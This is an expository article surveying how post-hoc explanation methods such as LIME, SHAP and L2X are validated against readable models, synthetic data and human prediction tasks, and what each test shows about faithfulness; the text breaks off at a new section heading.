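# Four ways to validate post-hoc explanation methods, and how each trades certainty about faithfulness against realism

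## What it means to validate an explanation method

People use post-hoc explanation methods to find out why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output. Most of these methods identify parts of the input, such as words in a text, columns in a table, or regions of an image. They are needed because a modern neural network has millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network rejected one loan application and approved the next. Validating an explanation method means checking that its explanations are correct, which is hard because for most networks nobody knows the correct explanation.

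A creditor in the United States that turns down an applicant must send a notice giving the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine one bank's proposal to pick those reasons with an explanation method. If the method is wrong, the notice will give the applicant the wrong reasons.

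A simpler case is a classifier that reads film reviews and scores each from 0 (hostile) to 1 (glowing). It gives "The movie was very good." a score of 0.9, and an explanation method highlights "very" and "good". The highlights look right. Suppose the classifier also agrees with human labels on 94% of reviews not used in its training. This accuracy doesn't support the highlights, because it only compares outputs with labels. Two classifiers can return the same score for every review in the test set, and so have the same accuracy, while one relies on adjectives and the other on the names of a few prolific reviewers who like every film.

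The 94% comes from a real case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached that accuracy on held-out posts. Among the words it relied on were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. A pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task, is a *shortcut*. For this classifier, an explanation method that highlighted "Posting" would look broken and be right, and one that highlighted "God" might look sensible and be wrong. (Ribeiro and colleagues found the shortcut with their own explanation method, which is a slightly circular way to learn about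 a model, though the word counts bear them out.)

The classifier is the *target model*, the model that someone wants explained, and the method that highlights words is the *explainer*. A *feature* is a unit of the input, such as a word, a table column or an image region. An *attribution* is the score the explainer gives a feature for its importance to one output. Highlighting means colouring in the features with the highest scores.

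Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects what the target model did, from *plausibility*, how convincing the explanation is to people. Most of the later argument depends on this distinction. An explanation can have either without the other. One of their examples is a text generator that learns from explanations people have written. It will produce human-sounding reasons for a model's decision, but nothing guarantees that those reasons were the model's. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it, and thought this might be the worst case of all. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still uses the distinction and adds *utility*,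 whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do.

A test of faithfulness also needs a *ground truth*, the reference answer against which it scores an explanation. The term can mean either the features responsible for the label in the process that produced the data or the features that actually influenced the model, a distinction Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) draw in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. In the newsgroup case, the label depends on words about religion, but the classifierVrelied on "Posting". Faithfulness concerns the classifier, so an explainer that reveals its shortcut should get the highest score. However, a reader who sees an odd highlight cannot tell whether the explainer or the model failed, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*.

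### Three explainers that recur

LIME, SHAP and L2X appear often in validation studies. All three can treat the target model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper, fits a simple model to the target model's behaviour around one input. For a text it goes like this:

1. Write the review as a row of ones, one for each word present.
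2. Make perturbed copies by turning some of the ones into zeros, which means deleting those words. Both the choice of words and their number are random.
3. Run the target model on each copy and record the score.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original. The weight is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between copy and original and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
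5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded scores from the ones and zeros, with the smallest weighted squared error, and let at most $K$ words have a coefficient other than zero.

The coefficients are the attribution. The limit $K$ is there because readers can't take in hundreds of weighted words. With 5,000 perturbed copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest (a model that pools many decision trees), and about ten minutes for a large image network. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged the design's main weakness: if the target model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

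SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from a problem in game theory, how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. The features are the players and the target model's output is the winnings. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give each feature its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

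Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ ranges over every subset without feature $i$, and $f(S)$ is the target model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the Shapley value is the feature's average effect on the output across all orders of adding the features.

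Suppose the film classifier follows a crude rule: it scores a text 0.9 if it contains "very good", 0.6 if it contains "good" without "very", and 0 otherwise. Adding "very" before "good" leaves the score at 0, and adding it after "good" raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9, so its average effect is 0.15. Adding "good" raises the score by 0.6 if it comes before "very" and by 0.9 if it comes after, an average of 0.75. The other three words have no effect, so the average effects sum to 0.9, the score being explained.

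Lundberg and Lee require attributions to have three properties. Local accuracy requires that the attributions, plus the model's output when no features are known, add up to the actual output. Missingness requires that absent features get zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's attribution does not fall. Lundberg and Lee showed that among additive attributions, only Shapley values have all three properties.

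Shapley values are hard to compute because the number of subsets doubles with every extra word, so a review of twenty words has more than a million. Most models also cannot accept an input with missing features. SHAP therefore defines $f(S)$ as the model's expected output given only the features in $S$, and in practice estimates this by filling in the missing features with values drawn from other data, as if the features were independent. Kernel SHAP then obtains all the Shapley values at once from a weighted linear regression. LIME fits the same kind of regression with different weights, which Ribeiro and colleagues chose heuristically, whereas Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that recover Shapley values.

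*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) presents L2X, a method that does most of its computation in advance, during training. L2X aims to select the $k$ features with the highest mutual information with the target model's output, meaning the $k$ features that most reduce uncertainty about that output. It trains two networks together. The first, a selector, gives every input feature an importance score and uses the scores to draw $k$ features, through a smoothed version of random sampling that lets training adjust the scores. The second network receives only those features, with the rest set to zero, and is trained to reproduce the target model's output. The selector improves by choosing features that let the second network succeed. Training maximises a lower bound on the mutual information because the exact quantity is intractable for a generic model.

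Once trained, the selector explains a new input in a single pass and returns the $k$ highest-scoring features, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP need thousands of runs of the target model for each input. The user has to choose $k$. In the Oxford thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) calls this a major limitation, since one review may have a single important word and the next may have five.

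LIME and SHAP divide an output among the features. L2X looks for something closer to a *sufficient subset*, a set of features that alone yields (almost) the same output as the full input. Because their aims differ, these methods can give different explanations of the same prediction.

### Four ways of checking an explainer

In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) sorted the common tests of explainers into four types. Camburu kept the same four in a 2020 thesis, with small changes of wording.

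The most direct test uses a target model simple enough to read. In a linear regression, the coefficients show how much each feature counts, and in a small decision tree, anyone can follow an input's path. The tester compares the explainer's answer with what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models of this sort. Camburu and colleagues grant that the comparison measures faithfulness accurately, but they caution that such models may not represent the large, intricate networks people use in practice.

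A researcher can also leave the model complicated and control the data. The researcher writes a rule that sets the label, and so knows which features matter, then trains a network of any size on examples that follow the rule. Chen and colleagues did this for L2X with four artificial tasks. In one, each input is a list of ten random numbers, and only the first two affect the label. Camburu and colleagues object that an artificial task may still lead the network to learn a simpler function than real applications need, which makes the network easier to explain. The rule is also ground truth only about the data, so researchers still have to show that the network learned it.

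When testing explanation methods on a real model and real data, researchers often assume that an accurate model behaves reasonably. For example, they assume that a good sentiment classifier must rely on adjectives and adverbs that agree with the sentiment it predicts. Camburu and colleagues cite another example, in which Pörner and colleagues studied models that predict whether a verb should be singular or plural from the words before it. Pörner and colleagues assumed that such a model must be relying on a noun it had identified as the subject, so an explainer did well in their test if it pointed to that noun. Camburu and colleagues consider tests like this unreliable because networks can reach high accuracy by relying on surprising artefacts in the data, and an explainer that correctly points to those artefacts would then score badly.

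The remaining approach, the *prediction task*, relies on people. Participants see a series of the target model's predictions with explanations, then infer what the model will output on a separate set of examples. If they consistently predict better after seeing one explainer's output than another's, the tester concludes that the first explainer is better. In 2019 Camburu and colleagues called this approach expensive for complex networks but a good proxy for the real-world use of explanations. The thesis calls it "arguably the most effective" type for the same reason, but still recommends running cheaper automatic checks first.

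In many studies described as "human evaluation", participants judge whether the highlighted words make sense or fit the model's prediction, rather than predicting anything themselves. This measures plausibility. Camburu and colleagues classify crowd-sourced judgements of this kind under the assumption of reasonable behaviour, which seems right. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude them from tests of faithfulness, arguing that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They do, however, list the prediction task among the existing ways of testing faithfulness. That task compares participants' answers with the model's output, whereas plausibility judgements compare the explanation with participants' own sense of what matters.

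### Certainty and realism

*Realism* is how closely a test's model, data and task resemble those that people meet in practice. The approaches trade it against certainty that the reference answer describes what the target model did. A linear regression's workings are fully known, but people rarely need LIME to explain one. They do want explanations of models like a hospital's diagnostic network, for which the ground truth is mostly unavailable. Researchers can a remove a feature and watch the output instead, but on natural data, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note, something usually has to replace the feature, and the replacement may produce an input unlike anything the model saw in training.

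The prediction task fits this trade-off less neatly. Its reference answer is the target model's own output on new examples, which anyone can look up, and the model can be as realistic as the budget allows. But accurate predictions don't prove that the explanations were faithful, because participants may have guessed that the model would usually be correct.

Dembinsky and colleagues describe a related tension. Tests that alter the model or need specially prepared data can compare explainers as methods, but only tests on the model and data actually in use can measure the quality of an explanation in that setting. A benchmark of artificial data may therefore be quite useful to a researcher choosing between LIME and SHAP, but it is little help to a bank that wants to know whether its letter to one applicant is right.

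### Passing and failing

A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. Suppose the film classifier uses only the crude rule above, and an explainer ranks "movie" as the most important word. That one mistake disproves the claim that the explainer is faithful to every model, whatever it gets right later. If it instead ranks "good" first and "very" second, it is right about one review and one very simple classifier, but we know little more than before about its reliability on other reviews and other models. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about one family of tests. They note that a counterexample is enough to disprove faithfulness, while a proof would need a very large number of cases or even every possible input. Camburu and colleagues apply the same logic to their own test, which uses a network trained on real beer reviews. They call the test necessary but not sufficient,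 and count an error against an explainer only where they can guarantee that it made one.

All of this depends on a sound ground truth. If the reference answer is an assumption about how good models behave, a failure may mean that either the explainer or the assumption is wrong, so it is much weaker evidence against the explainer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think that refutation has become too easy. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and must go wrong for some inputs, and researchers who look for failures will keep finding them. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. This is good advice, but a failed test still supports a firmer conclusion than a passed one. If an explainer errs on, say, 30% of inputs for which the tester can guarantee the answer, that is a firm finding about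 those inputs, whereas an explainer that errs on none of them may still do badly on the next model.

Camburu and colleagues presented their four types as the common ones, and many tests fall outside them. Dembinsky and colleagues collected more than 400 metrics from 362 sources and grouped them into 41 families. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who report the count, take the variety as a sign that researchers do not agree on how to assess an explanation. Some families measure something other than faithfulness, such as an explanation's length or computing time. Others test faithfulness in other ways, such as deleting the highlighted features and measuring the change in output, or scrambling the target model's parameters to see whether the explanation changes. Only two of the 41 families depend on an answer fixed beforehand. One, comparison with a model simple enough to read, has 12 references.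 The other, comparison with a dataset that comes with its own answers, has 119, more than any other family. But it combines artificial data, whose designer knows which features matter, with human annotations, which record what people thought should matter.

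## Testing on models simple enough to read

A readable model lets a tester prove that an explainer is wrong. If a decision tree checks a review only for the words "refund" and "awful", an explainer that highlights "Tuesday" is wrong, and the tester can show this without consulting annotators or trusting the tree's accuracy. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) rank this kind of ground truth above human annotations and specially constructed data, because a model with known workings, which they call a white box, leaves no doubt about what it used.

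The approach also needs no participants, and a tester can repeat it on thousands of models. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) uses it to compare LIME, SHAP and a permutation method on 20 datasets, and recommends it as a first check on a new explainer, before human studies and other tests.

### LIME's recall test

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way when they introduced it. They used two sets of 2,000 product reviews, one about books and one about DVDs, and split each into 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing. On each set they trained two readable classifiers to separate positive reviews from negative ones: a decision tree and a sparse logistic regression, which adds up the weights of a few words and turns the total into a probability. They limited each classifier to at most ten words per review, and those words were the ground truth. Each explainer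 could also name up to ten words per review. They scored it by *recall*, the share of the words the classifier used that the explainer named, averaged over the test reviews.

The experiment compared LIME with three other methods. The Parzen method builds a smooth approximation of the classifier across the whole dataset, then picks the ten words to which that approximation is most sensitive. The greedy method repeatedly deletes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, until the prediction changes or it has deleted ten words. The random method picks ten words at random.

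LIME's recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both datasets. Parzen's was low, probably because a classifier with so many possible words is hard to approximate everywhere. The greedy method did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression and much worse on trees, where deleting one word often has no effect. Suppose a tree classifies a review as negative because it contains "awful", but would have classified it the same way because of "refund" if "awful" had been missing. Deleting "awful" then doesn't change the prediction, even though the tree used that word. LIME deletes words in random combinations, so some of its copies of the review lack both words.

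LIME did well on this test, but the scoring was generous. Each explainer could list ten words and the model used at most ten, so recall didn't penalise false positives. If the tree used three words, an explainer that listed those three and seven irrelevant ones would score 100%, even if it ranked the true words last or reversed their signs. The random baseline could also list ten words, so its score gives some idea of how much recall comes from list length alone. The greedy method was at a disadvantage because it stops as soon as the prediction changes and may return a shorter list. Logistic regression also suits LIME unusually well, since LIME's explanation is itself a sparse linear model.

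### A linear model with three answers

Recall only concerns which words a model used. Most explainers also score those words, and to check the scores, a tester has to know how much each word contributed. Working that out isn't trivial, even for a linear model.

Suppose a lender computes a risk score $f = 3a + b$, where $a$ is the number of payments an applicant has missed and $b$ is the change in the number of their open loans over the past year. The average applicant has missed one payment and has the same number of open loans as a year ago, so the means of $a$ and $b$ are 1 and 0. One particular applicant has missed one payment and has four more open loans than a year ago, so the input is $(1, 4)$ and the score is 7.

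| Way of reading the model | $a$ | $b$ | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 1 | Change in the score per extra unit |
| Weight times value | 3 | 4 | Difference from an applicant with zeros |
| Shapley value, independent features | 0 | 4 | Difference from the average applicant |

Every row accurately describes the same formula. The last row uses Lundberg and Lee's result that, for a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the weight times the feature's difference from its mean. The two Shapley values add up to 4, the gap between this applicant's 7 and the average applicant's 3. A refusal letter based on the weights would list the missed payment first, but one based on Shapley values would leave it out because the average applicant has missed a payment too.

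So even here the ground truth needs a convention. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list zeros, the mean and samples from the training data among the common reference points, and think that asking which of two attribution methods is correct is usually ill-posed. If the features are correlated, there is a further choice. A missing feature can take values from its overall distribution or from its distribution given the known features, and the two produce different Shapley values. (Explainers that select features instead of scoring them need another convention again.)

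A tester can handle this by stating a convention and converting every explainer's output to it before marking. Without the conversion, someone who marked SHAP against the raw weights would wrongly record an error of 3 on the missed payment. Carmichael and Scheirer found that two earlier studies had used regression coefficients as the ground truth for explainers like LIME and SHAP. Their earlier paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), similarly criticizes a benchmark by Guidotti for using the slope of the output with respect to each feature. A feature with a weight of −2 and a value of −3 has a negative slope but adds 6 to the output.

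### Additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer's own test uses models whose output is a sum of separate parts:

$$F(x)=\sum_{j} f_j(x_{D_j})$$

Each part $f_j$ takes a group of features $D_j$, and its value is its contribution to the model's output. The part can be a formula, a smooth curve or a small neural network. A program can read off the contributions even when no person could follow the part itself, so a model that is "simple enough to read" can still be quite complex. Some of the models tested had 1,024 features.

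One difficulty is that a part may combine several features. If the model contains $x_2x_3$, that product makes a single contribution, whereas LIME and SHAP score $x_2$ and $x_3$ separately. Carmichael and Scheirer deal with this through a matching procedure:

1. Link each part of the model to every explainer score that shares a feature with it.
2. Put everything connected by links, directly or through a chain, into one group.
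3. In each group, compare the sum of the model's contributions with the sum of the explainer's scores.

For the model $F = x_1 + x_2x_3$ and the input $(5, 2, 3)$, the true contributions are 5 from $x_1$ and 6 from $x_2x_3$. An explainer that scores the three features 5, 3 and 3 gets full marks because the last two scores add up to 6. An explainer that scores them 5, −94 and 100 also gets full marks, for the same reason.

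They also convert the LIME and SHAP scores. For LIME, they undo its rescaling of the data and multiply its coefficients by the feature values. For SHAP, they add back the average contributions, because its scores are measured relative to the average.

They first generated 2,000 random formulas, discarded 16 that did not yield real numbers, and ran five explainers on the rest: LIME; Kernel SHAP; SHAPR, a version of SHAP that allows for correlated features; MAPLE, which fits a local linear model with help from a random forest; and partial dependence plots, which track the average output as one feature varies. For all five, error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. Kernel SHAP had the lowest error. It also explained 91% of the models, while LIME explained 39%, often failing because its perturbed inputs fell outside the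 range where the formula was defined. Because the large models LIME could explain were the simpler ones, it appeared to improve as features were added.

They then trained additive models on real data and measured error as the cosine distance between the true and the reported contributions, where 0 means the two point in the same direction. On a dataset of home-equity loans, with a model built from smooth curves, SHAP's error was 0.003 and LIME's was 0.949. With an additive neural network on the same data, SHAP's error was 0.001 and LIME's was 0.193. Some failures would matter in practice. One network predicted Boston house prices partly from a variable based on the proportion of Black residents. SHAP tracked the effect closely, but LIME recovered only its average size and MAPLE missed it altogether.

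SHAP's lead is partly built into the comparison, though. When a part depends on one feature, the Shapley value is that part's value minus its average, and the conversion adds the average back. SHAP should therefore recover the true contribution almost exactly, apart from sampling error. LIME fits a line, whose slope measures how the output changes near the input, not how much the feature contributes. If a part is $x^2$ and $x$ is 3, the true contribution is 9. The tangent at that point has a slope of 6, so slope times value gives 18, and the remaining −9 goes into the intercept, which belongs to no feature. LIME could describe the model's local behaviour perfectly and still get the contribution wrong. The results are therefore good evidence against reading LIME's numbers as contributions, but weaker evidence that LIME misdescribes what the model does near an input.

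The matching also gets less informative as the models get more realistic. As more features interact, the groups grow and the test checks fewer separate numbers. If one part involves every feature, as in most deep networks, the test can only check whether the scores add up to the output, which Shapley values do by definition. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report how fine the matching is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure was 0.5 for a network that read handwritten digits by combining pixels in pairs.

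### Hand-built networks

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small neural networks by hand, so that each network shows one behaviour. They took the idea from software engineering, where a unit test checks that one piece of a program does one thing. The simplest network computes a weighted sum. Three others are more interesting:

- *Cancellation.* One feature wipes out the effect of another. A normal temperature is reassuring, unless the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.
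- *Interaction.* A yes-or-no feature switches the weight of another feature. Salary might count for more in the credit score of an older applicant than in that of a younger one.
- *A meaningful zero.* A heart rate of zero is important information, but an explainer may treat a zero as the absence of a feature.

Some of the tested explainers use gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each feature. Input × Gradient multiplies each slope by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a straight path from a baseline input, here all zeros, to the real one. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity on the real input with its activity on the baseline. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the features. The table gives each explainer's mean squared error on the hand-built networks, averaged over five trials.

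| Explainer | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Interaction | Meaningful zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 |
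| LIME (lasso) | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.004 |

All the methods handle a weighted sum. The gradient methods fail on cancellation because the cancelling feature pushes neurons to where their slope is zero, so both features get a score of zero. Input × Gradient also does very badly on the meaningful zero, probably because the slope at one point is a poor measure of the full effect of changing the feature.

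Some of the other errors also come from the choice of convention. Lee and colleagues define the ground truth by setting features to zero one after another, and the result depends on the order. Suppose a temperature reading would add 2 to the output and the drug cancels it. They remove the drug first, so the benchmark's answer is 2 for the temperature and −2 for the drug. Shapley values average over both orders and give 1 and −1. For interaction they use the opposite order and remove the salary first, so the applicant's age always gets zero. If a salary of 2 has a weight of 1 for the young and 3 for the old, an older applicant's output is 6. The benchmark's answer is 6 for salary and 0 for age, while the Shapley values are 4 and 2. Exact Shapley values would therefore fail both tests, and the 0.055 and 0.073 in the table may contain little real error. The convention doesn't explain Kernel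 SHAP's 0.470. Kernel SHAP estimates the same Shapley values as the sampling method, so most of the difference between them must be estimation error, quite possibly from too few samples for a network with 20 features.

In the test of the meaningful zero, Lee and colleagues say that a good explainer should give such a zero a non-zero score. But their ground truth is the change in output when the feature is set to zero, and a feature that is already zero produces no change. The perfect scores in the last column therefore show only that most explainers match a zero baseline, not that any of them would give the stopped heart a non-zero score.

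The benchmark's clearest success was finding a bug in Captum, a popular library of explainers. In one network, certain features add the same amount to the raw score of every class. This doesn't change the probabilities computed from those scores, so the features should get an attribution of zero. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on them, while every other explainer had an error of 0.000. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum's implementation. DeepLIFT's inventors recommend explaining the raw scores and then normalising the attributions, but Captum normalised when explaining the probabilities and not when explaining the raw scores. Following the inventors' recommendation reduced the error to zero. On an ordinary trained network for the same task, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, better than four of the six other explainers, so a tester who used only trained networks would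 probably have missed the bug.

### Explanations in words

Researchers can also use exact answers to test explanations written in sentences. Developers have started to ask language models why a *policy*, a rule or network that chooses an action in each situation, acted as it did. Other researchers had judged such explanations with human studies or a second language model. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, instead use a model checker, a program that works through every state a system can reach and computes exact probabilities. They applied it to seven small environments, including a slippery grid, a dam and the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. For every state, the checker gives the best achievable chance of reaching the goal and the chance after each possible action.

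They then asked three language models about states chosen to be difficult: which action was best and which was worst, whether a set of states contained a dead end, and whether every successful route had to pass through a given state. Qwen3.5 scored 0.85, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70 and the small Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43, below the 0.51 for random guessing. On randomly chosen states, the small model scored 0.55, about the same as the 0.54 for guessing.

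These scores are exact, but the ground truth describes the environment, not how any policy works. A policy may step right because right is the best move, or because it steps right everywhere. "Right is the best move" could be true in both cases but would explain only the first. Gross and Spieker acknowledge that they test against optimal behaviour, and they present passing as a necessary condition for faithful explanation. Even that seems a little strong, because someone who cannot work out the best move could still correctly report that a policy always steps right.

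### Small models and large networks

Camburu and colleagues question whether simple models are representative, and their doubt applies to all of these tests. Lee and colleagues accept that a method may perform differently on a hand-built network than in the real world. They reply that only a hand-built network has workings that are certain to be known, and that interactions and cancellations do occur in real applications. As with unit tests in software, a method needs to pass these tests, but passing does not guarantee that it will work in real applications.

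Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that does badly on their simple test models should not be expected to do well on ordinary neural networks, which contain more interactions, and larger ones. In the 2021 paper, they had already concluded that such an explainer should be kept away from users, whether or not users trust it.

This is a persuasive rule of thumb, but a simple model isn't always easier to explain. On cancellation, DeepLIFT's error was 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.061 on a trained one, although the trained network had only roughly learned the rule, so its ground truth is less certain. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so that fewer slopes vanish. LIME's error on the home-equity loans was likewise about five times larger for the smooth curves than for the neural network. Once the tester has ruled out a clash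 of conventions, a failure on a readable model is a good reason to look for the same fault in a trained network that behaves similarly, but it doesn't prove that the fault will be there.

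## Testing on data whose relevant features are set in advance

Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that a tester who writes the rule behind the labels can use a target model of any complexity. The tester can also add irrelevant features, generate as many examples as training requires, and design each task to expose a particular weakness of explainers, all without annotators.

### Four artificial tasks

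Chen and colleagues tested L2X on four such tasks, and researchers still use versions of them. Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, for instance, use them to test a newer relative of L2X. Each input is a list of ten independent random numbers, $X_1$ to $X_{10}$, almost all from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A formula turns the relevant numbers into a score $U$, and the label is 1 with probability $e^U/(1+e^U)$. (Some later versions swap the two labels, which doesn't affect which features matter.)

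| Task | Score $U$ | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | $X_1X_2$ | $X_1$, $X_2$ |
| Orange skin | $X_1^2+X_2^2+X_3^2+X_4^2-4$ | $X_1$ to $X_4$ |
| Nonlinear additive | $-100\sin(2X_1)+2\lvert X_2\rvert+X_3+e^{-X_4}$ | $X_1$ to $X_4$ |
| Switch | Orange skin on $X_2$ to $X_5$, or nonlinear additive on $X_6$ to $X_9$ | $X_1$ and whichever four are in use |

In XOR, neither feature carries any information about the label on its own. Raising $X_1$ raises the score if $X_2$ is positive and lowers it if $X_2$ is negative, so an explainer that examines features one at a time across the dataset will miss both. In orange skin, the score depends only on the distance from the origin, and the boundary between the labels is a sphere in four dimensions. Large positive and large negative values have the same effect, so any method that relies on an overall upward or downward trend will fail. In the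 nonlinear additive task, the effects of the four features are shaped like a wave, a V, a straight line and a falling curve.

Chen and colleagues designed the switch task specifically for methods that explain single predictions. $X_1$ comes from one of two normal distributions, centred on 3 and −3, and the choice of distribution determines which formula sets the label. Any single ranking of features for the whole dataset will therefore be wrong for many inputs.

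Chen and colleagues contradict themselves about the switch. They first say that $X_2$ to $X_5$ are relevant when $X_1$ comes from the distribution centred on 3, but a few lines later they say these features are relevant when it comes from the one centred on −3. *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022) restates the task using the first rule, but with $X_{10}$ as the switch. Anyone who generated data by one description and scored explanations by the other would penalise every correct explanation.

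For each task, Chen and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers and ran six explainers on it: L2X, LIME, Kernel SHAP, DeepLIFT, Input × Gradient (which they call Taylor) and Saliency, which uses the absolute value of each slope. For 10,000 inputs per task, they ranked each input's ten features by the explainer's scores and took the median rank of the relevant ones. The best possible median is 1.5 with two relevant features, 2.5 with four and 3 with five.

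L2X did best on the nonlinear additive and switch tasks, and tied for best with DeepLIFT and SHAP on XOR. On orange skin, all six methods had medians close to the best possible, and L2X and LIME were the most consistent across inputs.

However, Chen and colleagues gave L2X an advantage by setting $k$ to the true number of relevant features, which users rarely know. Ellinson and colleagues use a switch task in which three features matter for some inputs and five for others, so no single $k$ is right for every input.

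The median can also hide errors. Suppose an explainer ranks the four features in use first to fourth on the switch task, and ranks the switch itself last. The ranks of the relevant features are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and their median is 3, which is a perfect score. An explainer can therefore score perfectly while missing the switch every time, even though the task is meant to test explainers on a switch.

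Ellinson and colleagues show that methods like L2X can leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on cold days, and of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warm days, so temperature is important every day. But because L2X trains its two networks together and sets unselected features to zero, a zero in the temperature column can become a code for "warm". The second network then predicts profit correctly on warm days without receiving the temperature, and the explanation omits it.

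### What a low error rate shows

The formulas describe the network correctly only if it learned to use the relevant features. Chen and colleagues write that they can "safely assume" this from the network's error rate. They are assuming both that the network ignored the noise features and that it captured all the relevant ones.

The first part is fairly safe here because the ten numbers are independent. The noise features contain no information about the label, and a network that relied on them would do worse on new data. But the error rate has to be compared with the lowest achievable one, which may be high. If the labels in XOR are random draws with the stated probabilities, even someone who knew the formula could predict only about 63% of them, so a network that is wrong on 37% of inputs may have learned the task perfectly.

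The second part is doubtful for the nonlinear additive task. The term $-100\sin(2X_1)$ is usually far larger than the other three terms combined. The sign of $\sin(2X_1)$ alone is enough to predict the more probable label for about 99% of inputs, so a network could use only $X_1$ and lose at most about one percentage point of accuracy. An explainer that ranked $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_4$ among the noise might then be describing the network correctly, yet it would score worse on the test. Ellinson and colleagues use a milder version, with $-10\sin(0.2X_7)$ as the first term, so that the four effects are similar in size.

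### Truth about the data and truth about the model

The problem gets worse when features are not independent. Suppose a tester generates artificial film reviews from templates. Every positive review contains "superb" and "five stars", and every negative one contains "dreary" and "one star". The tester records only the adjectives as the relevant features. One network learns to classify reviews by the adjective and another by the number of stars, and both classify every review correctly. An explainer that highlights "superb" for the second network gets full marks even though that network doesn't use the word, while one that correctly highlights "five" scores nothing.

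The adjectives are ground truth about the data, or at least about what the tester intended. When several features carry the same information, a model's accuracy doesn't show which of them it uses. Lee and colleagues connect this with what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. A designer can avoid the problem by making the features independent, as Chen and colleagues did, but this makes the data less realistic because words in real reviews are far from independent.

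*Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments by Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer in which deep networks did not necessarily use the important features built into artificial datasets. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes a test that nevertheless requires the explanation of a trained network to give each feature a score close to its weight in the function that generated the labels. *AttributionLab* (2023) objects that there is "no guarantee that the network will use the same features", and uses synthetic networks as well as synthetic data.

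Lee and colleagues produced a mismatch of this kind on purpose. They placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In one set of images, every object appeared equally often on every background, and in another, certain objects tended to appear on certain backgrounds. They then measured how much of each explainer's attribution fell on the object. For a convolutional network, DeepLIFT's share dropped from 94% on the balanced images to 52% on the unbalanced ones, because the network trained on the unbalanced images had learned to use the background. That network was also more accurate, with 93% of test images right against 86%, so accuracy would have been a misleading guide to which network had learned the intended features.

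The assumption is still in use. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which tests methods that highlight regions of an image, warns that a network may recognise a bird by the trees behind it if that species appears only in front of trees. Its test places geometric shapes on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and assumes that the network bases its decision on the shapes. This is reasonable if the scenes carry no information about which shape is present, but it is still an assumption about the network.

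### Removing a part

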